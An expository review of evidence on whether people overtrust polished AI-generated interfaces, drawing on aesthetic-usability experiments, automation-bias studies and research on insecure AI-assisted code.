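# Whether developers overtrust AI-generated interface design because it looks polished

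## What overtrust in AI-generated design means and how it could be shown

AI interface generators turn a written description into the screens of a website or app and the code behind them. The result usually looks polished, with the finished, professional appearance people associate with a paid designer, whatever its underlying quality. Overtrust means relying on a system more than its actual reliability justifies. The concern is that people who build software this way see a finished-looking page and assume the design is sound when nobody has checked it. *Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern about product managers, engineers and others who review interfaces without design training. The paper did not measure overtrust in people, and the concern may apply to only some builders.

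### How the tools work and who uses them

A user types a request, say for a booking page for a small dental practice. A language model writes the code, and the tool runs it and shows a preview of the page next to the conversation. The user looks at the preview, perhaps clicks around, and asks for changes, such as a smaller header or a calendar in place of the list, until satisfied. v0, a tool from the web-hosting company Vercel, follows this pattern closely. According to Vercel's *What is v0?*, users can describe what they want in their preferred language, see a real-time preview, and put the app online with one click.

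Similar tools include Lovable, Bolt, Replit, Google's Firebase Studio, and the Artifacts and Canvas features in the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT. Claude Design, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 for making "polished visual work", also lets users comment on single elements of the page and adjust spacing and colour with sliders. *Software as Content* (2026) describes Lovable, Bolt and v0 generating databases and login systems from a single prompt, so one request can produce a great deal that the user never sees.

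Vibe coding means making software by describing it in ordinary language and judging the result mainly by running it. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy coined the term in February 2025, in a post about accepting every change without reading it and pasting error messages back in until things mostly worked. Programmers seem to be more careful in practice. Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, analysed about eight and a half hours of video of programmers vibe coding and talking through what they were doing. They prompted, skimmed the code or tried out the app, and sometimes edited by hand, and their trust grew out of repeated checks. However, all of them could program, and people who broadcast their sessions may not be typical.

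Many users cannot program. Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026) reports that 80% of the platform's builders describe their roles as non-technical and that nearly two-thirds are outside the technology industry. These figures are the company's own and are unaudited, as Stan noted in *Lovable* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *'Now you can have an agent navigate it'*, reported a co-founder's statement that two-thirds of the Fortune 500 use Lovable, often after employees found it on their own.

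"Developer" now covers both a professional engineer and a shop owner building a first website, and evidence about one may not apply to the other. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), a survey of 162 vibe coders, compared non-coders, novices and professionals. All three groups were broadly aware that AI-generated code carries risks, but their ability to evaluate, debug and verify it depended on experience. People who cannot program can still check their work. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) follows a woman who does not program but built a Romanian-language app for managing school trips. She wrote a specification first, then tested the app and worked through its bugs. This is a single case, and she may have been unusually diligent.

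### What a preview shows and what it hides

Looking at a preview is a sensible way to judge an interface's layout, colour, type and wording, which are all visible on the screen. As *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) observes, a graphical interface can take a person a long time to make but very little time to assess. This quick assessment misses hidden defects, which are faults that do not show on the rendered page. Imteyaz and colleagues divide interface work into what a page contains, how it looks and how it behaves, and a preview is a good guide to the first two but a poor guide to behaviour.

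| Aspect | What the builder may see in the preview | What would expose the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Data handling | A form takes an entry and a thank-you message appears, but nothing reaches the database | Looking in the database afterwards |
| Error states | The page looks complete with its sample data | Trying an empty list, a lost connection or an expired card |
| Keyboard use | Menus open under the mouse | Putting the mouse away, or running a screen reader |
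| Security | A login screen appears and lets the builder in | Requesting another customer's records |
| Effects on end users | The checkout looks tidy and persuasive | A trial with customers, or a review for tricks that work against them |

A builder can find some of these faults in the preview, since previews generally respond to clicks. One click is enough to find a dead button, but the builder has to think of clicking it. Using a mouse won't reveal a missing form label, which is text in the code that a screen reader speaks aloud to a blind user. The vendors seem aware of the problem. In September 2026, Lovable bought a company called Sutro to make the workings of software understandable to the people building it.

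### Trust, reliance and overtrust

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a common definition of trust, in which a person who trusts an AI expects it to help them reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person then does, such as publishing the page, merging the code or skipping the test. A person's reliance doesn't always match their trust. For example, a developer may say in a survey that she distrusts AI and still publish its output unread because the deadline is tomorrow.

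Calibrated trust, a term from Lee and See's work on automation, is trust that rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the task at hand. According to *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), too much trust (overtrust) exposes people to preventable harm, while too little (undertrust) deprives them of the benefits of systems that work. The goal is therefore appropriate reliance, as *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes it, rather than high trust. The same paper adds that much research still asks people for one overall trust rating, although calibration depends on how trust compares with the system's actual capability.

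That complaint matters a good deal for design tools, because the same tool may deserve plenty of trust for a colour scheme and very little for a login system. *Can you feel the vibes?* (2025) quotes a student who rated the quality of Lovable's output at 9.5 out of 10. We can't tell whether that rating was too high without knowing whether the student was thinking of the looks or the code, and how good the output was.

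Asking people whether they overtrust does not help much either. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) finds broad agreement across disciplines that overreliance is usually unintentional and produces measurable failures of judgement or oversight. Researchers therefore have to watch what people do and then inspect what they accepted.

### What a demonstration would need

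To show that polish leads developers to overtrust generated design, a study needs to establish three things:

- People relied on the output. They published it, approved it or stopped checking it.
- The output was worse than they supposed. This takes a measure of what they expected and a separate measure of what was there.
- Polish caused the difference. The same people would have expected less, or checked more, if the same page had looked rough.

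Causation is the hardest of these to establish. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) explains that trust counts as appropriate when the system's trustworthiness causes it, and that researchers typically test for this by varying the trustworthiness and measuring how much people rely on the system. A test of polish has to keep the faults fixed instead, vary only the appearance, and measure whether reliance changes. Researchers could take one generated checkout page with six planted faults, produce a polished and a plain version, and randomly assign developers to one of them. They would then record who publishes the page, how long each person tests it, and how many faults each expects to remain. Adding a fault-free page in both styles would also show whether the developers can distinguish faulty pages from fault-free ones at all.

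Weaker study designs still provide some evidence, but less. An audit that finds faults in generated pages doesn't show whether anyone relied on those pages. Observing developers publish faulty pages comes closer to showing overtrust, but the same developers might have published equally faulty pages that looked plain. They may never have learned to check keyboard access, or they may have run out of time. They may also have shown automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output and give too little weight to signs that it is wrong, which can occur without polish. Experiments on the aesthetic-usability effect, the tendency to judge an attractive interface easier to use than an unattractive one that works the same way, do isolate the effect of looks, but people can judge a page usable without relying on it.

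### Why polish was once evidence, and why cheap polish is weaker

People have long judged quality by appearance. In the 2002 study *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?*, 2,684 people compared the credibility of live websites and explained their judgements. They mentioned the look of the design most often, in 46.1% of comments, and privacy policies in less than 1%. For finance sites, the share mentioning design rose to 54.6%, and the study suggests that participants may have relied on other cues because they lacked the expertise to judge the financial information. The participants were web users, not developers, but a founder who cannot read code is in much the same position as someone who cannot judge a finance site's information.

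The habit of judging a design's hidden quality by its looks had some basis. In *The Interplay Between Web Aesthetics and Accessibility*, Mbipom and Harper (2011) asked 30 sighted users to judge the looks of 50 homepages, and 11 experts then audited a selection of the pages for barriers to people with visual impairments. Pages that the users found visually clean tended to be more accessible. Expressive, showier designs had no such link, so even in 2011 only one kind of visual appeal was a sign of accessibility.

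Polish was plausibly a sign of quality because it was expensive. When a finished page took weeks of skilled work, a team that had paid for the finish had probably paid for some testing too, and careless teams tended to leave visible flaws. That reasoning weakens as polish gets cheaper. Anthropic's *How the product designer who built Claude Design uses it* contrasts the old and new ways of making a clickable prototype. Designers used to draw every state of every screen and wire them together by hand, whereas now the designer supplies the assets and asks Claude to make it work.

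Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the change exact. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose half of all pages are sound, and that 80% of sound pages look polished but only 20% of unsound ones do. The probability that a polished page is sound is then

(0.80 × 0.5) / (0.80 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.5) = 0.80.

Now suppose a tool makes nearly everything look good, so that 95% of sound pages and 90% of unsound pages look polished:

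(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) ≈ 0.51.

Polish used to raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.80, but now raises it only to 0.51. Someone who learned the old numbers and still judges by them will be overconfident by 29 percentage points about every polished page, even though they are no more careless than before.

The example keeps the share of sound pages at half, which may understate the tools' quality. If the tools raised that share to 80%, a polished page would be sound with probability 0.81, and the old habit would give about the right figure, but only because most pages would be sound. The habit would not help anyone pick out the unsound pages, which would look nearly as good as the sound ones. Whether easily produced polish leads to overtrust therefore depends on how good the output is, so output quality needs to be measured separately.

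Writing offers a useful parallel, because AI made polished prose easy to produce before it did the same for interfaces. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.1 million scientific preprints. More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication in papers written without AI, but a lower chance in AI-assisted papers. This result is stronger than the invented example, in which polish only stops being informative. The researchers inferred AI use from the wording of abstracts and do not claim to have shown cause. Complex prose is also only roughly comparable to a polished interface.

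Readers can adapt, however. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) tracked how employers responded after the job platform Freelancer.com introduced a one-click AI cover-letter writer in April 2023. The correlation between how closely a letter matched the job post and whether its writer got a callback fell by 52%. The fall began within a month and was larger among experienced employers. Employers also gave more weight to work histories. This seems to be how calibrated readers should respond when a signal becomes too easy to produce, and it counts against the idea that people keep trusting such polish indefinitely.

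(Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "Calibrated readers would respond in this way, and the result counts against the idea that people go on trusting cheap polish indefinitely.")

Developers may learn in the same way. But an employer on that platform got a lot of practice, seeing about fifty bids for an average job, while a founder building one app gets hardly any. Discounting a bad signal also doesn't restore the information it used to carry. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, simulated a market in which written applications no longer reveal anything about ability. Employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

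### When accepting output unchecked is reasonable

Checking is worth the time only when the likely harm from a missed fault outweighs the effort of looking for it. Wang and colleagues interviewed 17 engineers in 2022, when AI tools mostly suggested a few lines of code at a time, and found that they adjusted their trust to the stakes and complexity of the task. One engineer trusted suggestions that might not even run, because they were easy to fix afterwards.

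Prototypes are the obvious case in design. Adobe Design's *From mockups to momentum* describes designers who use AI-coded prototypes to try out ideas with live content before a product's requirements are settled. A broken login does little harm at that stage. Accepting code quickly can also be justified if someone will check it later. Vercel's documentation describes how a developer can go from the same prompt either to deploying to production immediately or to opening a pull request, which submits the code to colleagues for review. A developer who opens a pull request without testing anything has not overtrusted the tool, as long as a colleague reads the code and knows what to look for. Problems arise when a prototype becomes the product without anyone deciding that it should, or when the builder and the reviewer each assume that the other did the checking.

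## Attractive cash machine screens and judgements of usability

Research on whether looks affect judgements of an interface's usability began with cash machines. In *Apparent Usability vs. Inherent Usability*, Kurosu and Kashimura (1995) asked what makes a screen look easy to use to someone who has never touched it. Both worked for the electronics company Hitachi, and their reasons were partly commercial, since making a product easy to use does little good if customers find it too unappealing to buy.

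Twenty-six people, mostly designers and engineers, each arranged the same set of parts on a screen in whatever way seemed best. The parts included number keys, a cancel key, a main display and a picture of a lady, and the layouts differed only in where these were placed. Without using a machine, 252 students then rated every layout on two ten-point scales for how beautiful it was and how easy to use it looked.

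Layouts that the students found beautiful also tended to look easy to use. The correlation was 0.589, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives about 0.35, so differences in beauty account for roughly a third of the differences in apparent ease.

Kurosu and Kashimura also tested whether apparent ease of use was related to what they called inherent usability. They drew seven rules from interviews with interface designers, such as putting the main display at the upper left and keeping the cancel key well away from the number keys, and measured how closely each layout followed each rule. Five of the seven measures had almost no relationship with how easy the layouts looked (between −0.13 and 0.14), and the position of the yen key had a weak negative one. Only the type of keypad had a strong relationship, at 0.730. That is higher than the figure for beauty, but it is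 a coefficient for categories, so the two are not strictly comparable.

Kurosu and Kashimura never measured how easy the screens actually were to use. In their paper, "inherent usability" means how well a screen matched what designers believed would help. They also didn't report how looks related to the seven rules. Popular accounts often misdescribe the study. Laws of UX, a website that collects design principles, says it compared looks with actual ease of use.

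### The replication in Israel

Noam Tractinsky, an Israeli researcher, heard the Hitachi result at a conference and doubted it. In *Replicating and Extending Research on Relations between Visual Aesthetics and Usability* (Tractinsky, 2013), he recalls setting out to show that it was either wrong or peculiar to Japan because of the country's long aesthetic tradition. He translated the 26 layouts into Hebrew, replaced the lady with an hourglass, and ran three experiments, reported in *Aesthetics and Apparent Usability* (Tractinsky, 1997).

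In the first experiment, 104 engineering students rated each layout for both beauty and apparent ease of use while it was on a projector screen, as in Japan. Someone who has just given a layout an 8 for beauty may give it another 8 for ease out of habit, so in the second experiment 81 students rated all the layouts for one quality before starting on the other. In the third, 108 students worked alone at computers, with the layouts in random order. The correlations between beauty and apparent ease were 0.921, 0.832 and 0.920, all well above the Japanese figure.

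These correlations are between average ratings of each layout. Averaging over a hundred people removes most individual disagreement, so a correlation of 0.92 doesn't mean that one person's two ratings match that closely. The Israeli averages were also more spread out, from 3.5 to 8.5 for beauty compared with 5.2 to 6.8 in Japan, which may explain some of the gap between the two countries' correlations.

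The keypad result, however, differed between Japan and Israel. The designers in Japan had advised against horizontal number keys, partly because they make hand movements inefficient. Yet all four layouts with horizontal keys reached the top category for apparent ease in Japan, while in Israel all four fell into the bottom two. How easy a screen looks seems to depend on what people are used to as well as on beauty.

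### Ratings after people had used the machine

A rating at first sight is a weak test because people have little to go on except looks. For *What is beautiful is usable*, Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar (2000) therefore had people use a simulated cash machine, and built faults into some versions.

The experimenters recruited 132 industrial engineering students and analysed the results for 124, excluding eight who saw too little difference between the best- and worst-looking layouts. Each student first rated nine of the original layouts for beauty, ease of use and amount of information, then used one they had rated high, medium or low for beauty. The machine worked properly for half the students, while the rest had delays averaging nine seconds per task, buttons that didn't respond to the first press and, in one task, a blocked shortcut. The experimenters told everyone to work quickly through eleven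 tasks, such as withdrawing cash or checking a balance.

The faults increased the average task time from 23.5 to 37.5 seconds. But when students rated their machine's usability afterwards, its looks significantly affected their ratings (p < 0.01) and the faults did not. The correlation between beauty and perceived ease of use was 0.66 before students used the machines and 0.71 after.

This is the most striking result in the early literature and the closest to the worry about AI-generated pages, since the students had just sat through the delays and pressed the buttons that didn't work. It calls for some caution because the students answered only one question about each quality, in a short session. The faults hardly changed ratings of the best-looking machines, but ratings fell slightly for faulty machines of medium or low attractiveness, so a larger study might have found an effect there.

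The cash machine experiments also leave it unclear whether beauty itself made layouts seem easier to use. Sonderegger and Sauer (2010) point out that the experiments did not manipulate looks, so beauty and ease of use may have varied together. The experimenters sorted existing layouts by how much people liked them, and the attractive ones may really have been easier to use. Tractinsky and colleagues found that students were no faster on attractive layouts than on ugly ones, which counts against this to some extent, but a layout can be easier to understand without being faster to use.

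### Changing the looks and nothing else

In *Changing only the aesthetic features of a product can affect its apparent usability*, Monk and Lelos (2007) bought pairs of can openers in four models and painted some an attractive red and others a blotchy green, which could hardly affect how well they opened tins. Twenty students tried either the four attractive openers or the four ugly ones. They rated the attractive set 3.13 out of 5 for ease of use and the ugly set 2.53.

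Results were mixed among people over 60. In one group of 32, who rated both looks and ease of use, the screens' attractiveness had no significant effect on ratings of ease. Another 32 rated only ease of use, and gave the attractive set 3.08 and the ugly set 2.80. So looks alone can modestly raise ratings of ease, even among people who have just used the product, but they don't always do so.

An experiment with an online shop contradicts the cash machine result. Tuch, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *Is beautiful really usable?*, built four versions of the same shop, combining good or poor looks with good or poor usability. Eighty people each searched one version for particular items and rated it on established questionnaires before and after. Looks had no effect on perceived usability. Instead, usability affected how beautiful people found the shop after using it. Bargas-Avila (2012), in *Is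 beautiful usable?*, explains that the shops with poor usability frustrated people and put them in a bad mood, which lowered their ratings of the shops' beauty.

One small experiment does not cancel another, and these two differ in too many ways to say which difference matters.

Results in the wider literature are just as uneven. In *The Inference of Perceived Usability From Beauty*, Hassenzahl and Monk (2010) reviewed 15 papers and found remarkable variation among 25 separate correlations between perceived beauty and perceived usability. They suspected that inconsistent methods were the cause, since researchers often had no system for choosing which products to test. The very high Israeli correlations are therefore a poor guide to the usual size of the effect.

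### Whether the effect fades

People usually use a product for longer than one laboratory session. *Visual aesthetics and user experience* (Sauer and Sonderegger, 2022) reviews the few experiments that lasted longer. In a 2012 study by Sonderegger and colleagues, people tested a mobile phone over two weeks. They at first perceived the attractive phone as more usable, but this advantage disappeared over that time. Other researchers have seen the effect weaken within a single session when people use a product repeatedly.

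Sauer and Sonderegger then ran their own seven-week experiment. Once a week, 110 people, mostly psychology students, carried out three tasks on an expensive coffee machine. The machine had either its original finish or a covering that a pilot group had rated the ugliest of five designs. For some participants, the experimenters also made the display harder to read and replaced labels such as "Espresso" with numbers. These changes lowered usability ratings, but the machine's appearance had no significant effect on the ratings. The effect of appearance also didn't change significantly over the weeks, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect can be absent than that it fades.

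Attractive interfaces may also work slightly better. Sauer and Sonderegger cite a 2019 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Thielsch and colleagues, which found that looks had a small positive effect on how well people perform. If this effect is real, it is reasonable to rate an attractive interface as a little easier to use, but a mistake to rate it as much easier or to fail to lower the rating when the interface goes wrong.

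### Why looks might raise the ratings

Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | How looks would raise a usability rating | A test that would help isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Halo effect | A good overall impression colours judgements of particular qualities | Ask about qualities unrelated to looks or ease of reading, and see whether those ratings rise too |
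| Processing fluency | The mind takes in the page easily, and the viewer mistakes this for ease of use | Make an attractive page harder to read without making it uglier |
| Mood | A pleasant page cheers people up, and cheerful people rate generously | Improve people's mood in some other way before showing them a plain page |
| Inference | The viewer assumes that a team careful about looks was careful about the rest | Tell viewers that the finish took no effort |

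The halo effect is the usual explanation. It fits the fact that people can judge a product's looks quickly, before they have used it. Tractinsky and colleagues found only a weak, negative correlation between students' ratings of a screen's beauty and their ratings of how much information it showed, so the students were not simply giving every question the same answer. This doesn't rule out a halo effect, because more information is not obviously better or worse.

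Processing fluency has less support as an explanation for judgements of interfaces, and Sauer and Sonderegger cite recent evidence against it. It may matter more for text. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* that people rating AI-written text can mistake fluent writing for true or useful content. They recommend splitting a text into single facts and checking each one. Their position paper draws on earlier psychology and reports no new experiment on interfaces.

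The online shop study gives some evidence that mood affects ratings, but there bad usability affected people's mood, which then affected their ratings of beauty. In *The influence of design aesthetics and user state in usability testing*, Sauer and Sonderegger (2011) varied both the looks of a phone and whether people had a good or bad experience beforehand. People perceived the more attractive design as more usable, but that finding alone doesn't show that mood was the reason.

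The explanations lead to different predictions about AI tools. If people infer quality from the effort behind a good finish, they should become harder to impress once they learn that the finish takes little effort, as the employers on Freelancer.com did with cover letters. A halo effect or a good mood could still influence people who know that a tool made the page in two minutes. The experiments above do not show which prediction is right, because they did not vary what people knew about how the interface was made.

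### AI-made screens rated blind

In *Usable but Conventional*, Romero, Wiese and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of study to AI-generated interfaces. They used five tools (Stitch, Uizard, UX Pilot, Lovable and Magic Patterns) to generate prototypes of a desktop system that proposes learning activities for autistic students. A researcher with interface design experience made five more prototypes without AI. 92 students, nearly all in computer science, rated all ten without being told which ones were AI-generated.

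The students used a questionnaire of eight adjective pairs, such as "confusing" and "clear", each scored from −3 to +3. Four pairs cover practical qualities and four cover interest and originality. Scores between −0.8 and 0.8 count as neutral.

AI and human prototypes were among both the best and the worst. UX Pilot's prototype had the highest overall average (0.720), closely followed by a human one (0.702), and the two lowest were both human (0.121 and 0.107). The five AI prototypes averaged 0.43 and the human designer's five averaged 0.37, a negligible gap. All ten overall averages fell within the neutral range. Practical qualities scored better than originality, which explains the paper's title.

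These ratings measure perceived usability, not task success. The prototypes were static images, so the students rated how "efficient" and "easy" they were without using them. A prototype with a broken save function would have scored the same as one that worked. In this respect, the study repeats the 1995 method with newer screens. The study also didn't measure beauty or polish directly, so it can't show whether the better-looking prototypes seemed more usable.

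The comparison with human work is limited too. One person made all the human prototypes. Everyone also saw the ten prototypes in the same order, so tiredness or comparison with the previous screen may have affected some scores. Still, the study suggests that AI-generated screens can make about as good a first impression as an experienced designer's, at least on students.

### What applies to a developer looking at a preview

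A developer who has received a generated page but not yet clicked anything is in much the same position as the students looking at cash machine layouts. There is fairly strong evidence that looks affect judgements at this stage. It is also a bad time to judge usability, according to *Expected usability is not a valid indicator of experienced usability* (Thielsch and colleagues, 2015).

Technical training does not seem to remove the effect. Tractinsky's participants were engineering students, and he and his colleagues thought it would be hard to find students better able to separate appearance from behaviour. They acknowledged that professionals, whom they did not test, might respond differently.

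The evidence is more encouraging once people have used the product, but only for faults they run into. Bad labels on a coffee machine annoy the person using it, but a developer can use a page with a hidden defect, such as a missing form label or an open database, and have no reason to revise a good first impression. The point about hidden defects is an inference, because the experiments planted faults that users could notice.

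The size of the effect carries over less well to AI-generated interfaces. The experiments compared attractive designs with unattractive ones, whereas an AI tool may give nearly everything a similar finish. Looks might then raise a developer's opinion of every page about equally. A developer who wrote the prompt also knows what each button should do, and may find the page easy to use for that reason, however it looks.

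Above all, these experiments measured ratings rather than reliance. Participants did not have to approve a design, publish it or choose how long to test it. Atlassian's randomised test of how AI polish affects people reviewing a proposal comes closer to measuring such a decision.

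## Programmers who accepted flawed AI answers and code

Research on automation bias examines what people do when a machine gives them bad advice. This is closer to the question of what developers accept than the cash machine experiments, which recorded people's opinions of a screen. The research began in aviation, and the advice in its experiments is often just a line of plain text.

A developer might accept a faulty page because she assumes the AI is usually right, because checking seems like too much effort, or because the page looks so convincing that she never thinks to check it. The remedy depends on the cause. Making generated pages look rougher would help only if presentation is the cause, while automated tests would do more for someone who finds checking tedious. Few studies separate these causes cleanly, but some leave out persuasive presentation and so show how much goes wrong without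 it.

### Errors in a simulated cockpit

Automation bias produces errors of omission and commission. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the machine did not report it, such as when a web developer publishes a page with missing form labels because the tool gave no warning. In a commission error, someone follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite contradictory information, such as when a developer pastes in the tool's suggested fix even though the documentation warns against it.

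*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half also had a monitoring aid that displayed a message when something needed a response and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

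The aid failed to report six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 among students without it. The aid recommended the wrong action on six other events, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times, although the correct information was on the same screen.

The students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated it. It reported 94% of events, but they estimated about 81%, and they underrated its recommendations by a similar amount. Students tended to make more errors if they felt the aid relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and map, or if they believed it made them more accurate.

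That belief was correct on average. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and those without it to about 84. Students with the aid got roughly 11 more events right where it worked and roughly six fewer where it failed. Using the aid was sensible, but following it when an accurate gauge contradicted it was a mistake.

### Workload, accountability and expertise

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that people become complacent and monitor automation less closely when they have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Skitka's students had to steer the whole time. A builder looking at a preview may have fewer distractions, unless she is also supervising several AI agents or answering customers.

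Making people accountable has had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability made no significant difference to how pilots performed in flight scenarios where the automation sometimes failed. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, cites another flight simulation in which responsibility for overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias. A company rule that developers answer for whatever they publish might therefore help, though perhaps not with the developers who most need it.

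In Skitka's next experiment, 48 pairs made about as many errors as 48 students working alone. This is discouraging for anyone who relies on a colleague to catch what they missed, although the co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to solve and could not watch all the time. Code review is a more deliberate check, but AI assistance may do little to help reviewers find the problems that matter most. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which reviewers with AI assistance raised more minor issues but found no additional serious defects.

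Expertise gives some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

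In other studies, experts doing their own work have resisted bad advice better. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while many of the others paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake. The survey's explanation is that people don't review the AI's recommendations properly when they have no reason to. If so, lack of effort causes more of the bias than trust does, at least in the laboratory. The mammogram results fit this explanation poorly, since reading mammograms is part of radiologists' normal work.

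A founder building her own app has a stake in the result but often lacks expertise. These studies make it hard to tell whether the stake or the expertise matters more.

### When correcting the AI takes extra effort

The largest experiment here also directly varied how much effort it took to correct an error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 US residents check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each table came with a figure "according to the AI", and participants were asked whether it was correct. The researchers had written these figures themselves to control which ones were wrong. Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect. Others also had to find the right figure in the table and type it in.

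Each participant checked ten tables. The researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure. Participants who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer of the AI's figures and let more errors through. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as evidence that people correct AI less when correcting it takes more work.

Yet accuracy was no lower among those who had to type in corrections (68%) than among those who did not (66%), and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. The extra work made people more reluctant to reject any figure, so they also wrongly rejected fewer correct ones. For someone checking code, the two kinds of error are rarely equally harmful. Accepting an unsound login system can expose every customer's records, which is far worse than losing an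 afternoon by rejecting a sound one. A builder who becomes more accepting in general could therefore do a lot of harm without becoming less accurate.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate, even after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Attitudes were not randomly assigned, so some other difference between the groups may explain these results.

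A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no meaningful effect. It also did not matter whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, which counts a little against the idea that first impressions determine everything that follows. But Bengio and colleagues cite other research in which early interactions with a system strongly shaped later behaviour, so the question remains open. The first impressions in this study came from the AI's accuracy, not its looks.

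The type of error made the biggest difference to whether participants caught it. They caught 82% of figures with a spelling mistake, such as a confused digit, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission, even though the rules were on the screen. Similarly, a builder checking a preview can see that a heading has the wrong date, but has to understand database permissions to notice that they are missing.

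Persuasive presentation can't explain these results, because every figure appeared in the same plain sentence. However, every figure was attributed to the AI, so the experiment does not show whether people would have accepted a human colleague's suggestions as readily.

### Insecure code and confident programmers

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people short programming tasks with security risks. Two-thirds were undergraduates and 15% were professionals. Thirty-three could use an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, while the other 14 worked without one. Everyone could search the web and had up to two hours.

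The researchers then inspected each solution for security mistakes. They dropped one task because its wording was too vague, which left five.

| Task | Secure solutions with the assistant | Secure solutions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message so that others can verify the sender (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open a file, but only from one permitted folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
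| Add a person to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

The group without the assistant was so small that 21% is three people. When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and controlled for experience and security training, the assistant's effect fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056), although they call it significant in their abstract. The pattern is suggestive, and the very low numbers in both groups show that many participants were already weak at security.

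Participants' confidence is more relevant to overtrust. On every task, people with the assistant rated their solutions as more secure, on average, than people without it did, even though their solutions were often less secure. Within the assistant group, those who trusted it most tended to have the worst solutions. On the folder task, people with insecure solutions rated their trust in the assistant at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for people with secure solutions.

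Some of this confidence may have had little to do with the assistant's quality. People who struggle through a task by hand may rate their own work lower, however good it is. A comparison group given good code by a human expert would have helped to separate relief at an easy task from trust in the AI, but the experiment did not include one.

One participant was careful but still submitted an insecure solution. The assistant's code for signing messages would not run because a line was missing. The participant worked out the problem from the error messages, fixed it, wrote tests, and submitted the solution once it passed. The tests checked whether the code signed messages, but not whether it did so securely.

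The database task also led to a flaw that was easy to miss. The assistant often wrote code that put the user's input directly into a database command, which lets an attacker add commands of their own. A quick trial wouldn't reveal the flaw because adding an ordinary name works. A sign-up form built on such code would look and behave as it should despite the flaw.

All three possible causes appear in participants' comments. One participant, who was weak at JavaScript, "trusted the machine to know more than I did". Another planned to trust the AI for now and test the code later, which sounds more like saving effort. A third trusted the assistant because "it used library functions", meaning it called ready-made code as an experienced programmer would. That participant was judging by appearance, though of code rather than of a page. Perry and colleagues did not vary any of these causes, so their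 experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

Security experience seemed to make participants more selective. Those who had it copied 6.7% of the assistant's outputs on the database task, while those without it copied 25.3%. Across the tasks, 87% of secure solutions involved substantial edits to the assistant's output.

### Later results on AI-written code

Other early results were milder. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which people writing C code with an assistant produced only about 10% more security bugs than people without one. Similarly, the assistant made no large difference in the C task in Perry's experiment. The 2024 paper also reports a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure code suggestions had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures are weak evidence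 about the code current tools produce.

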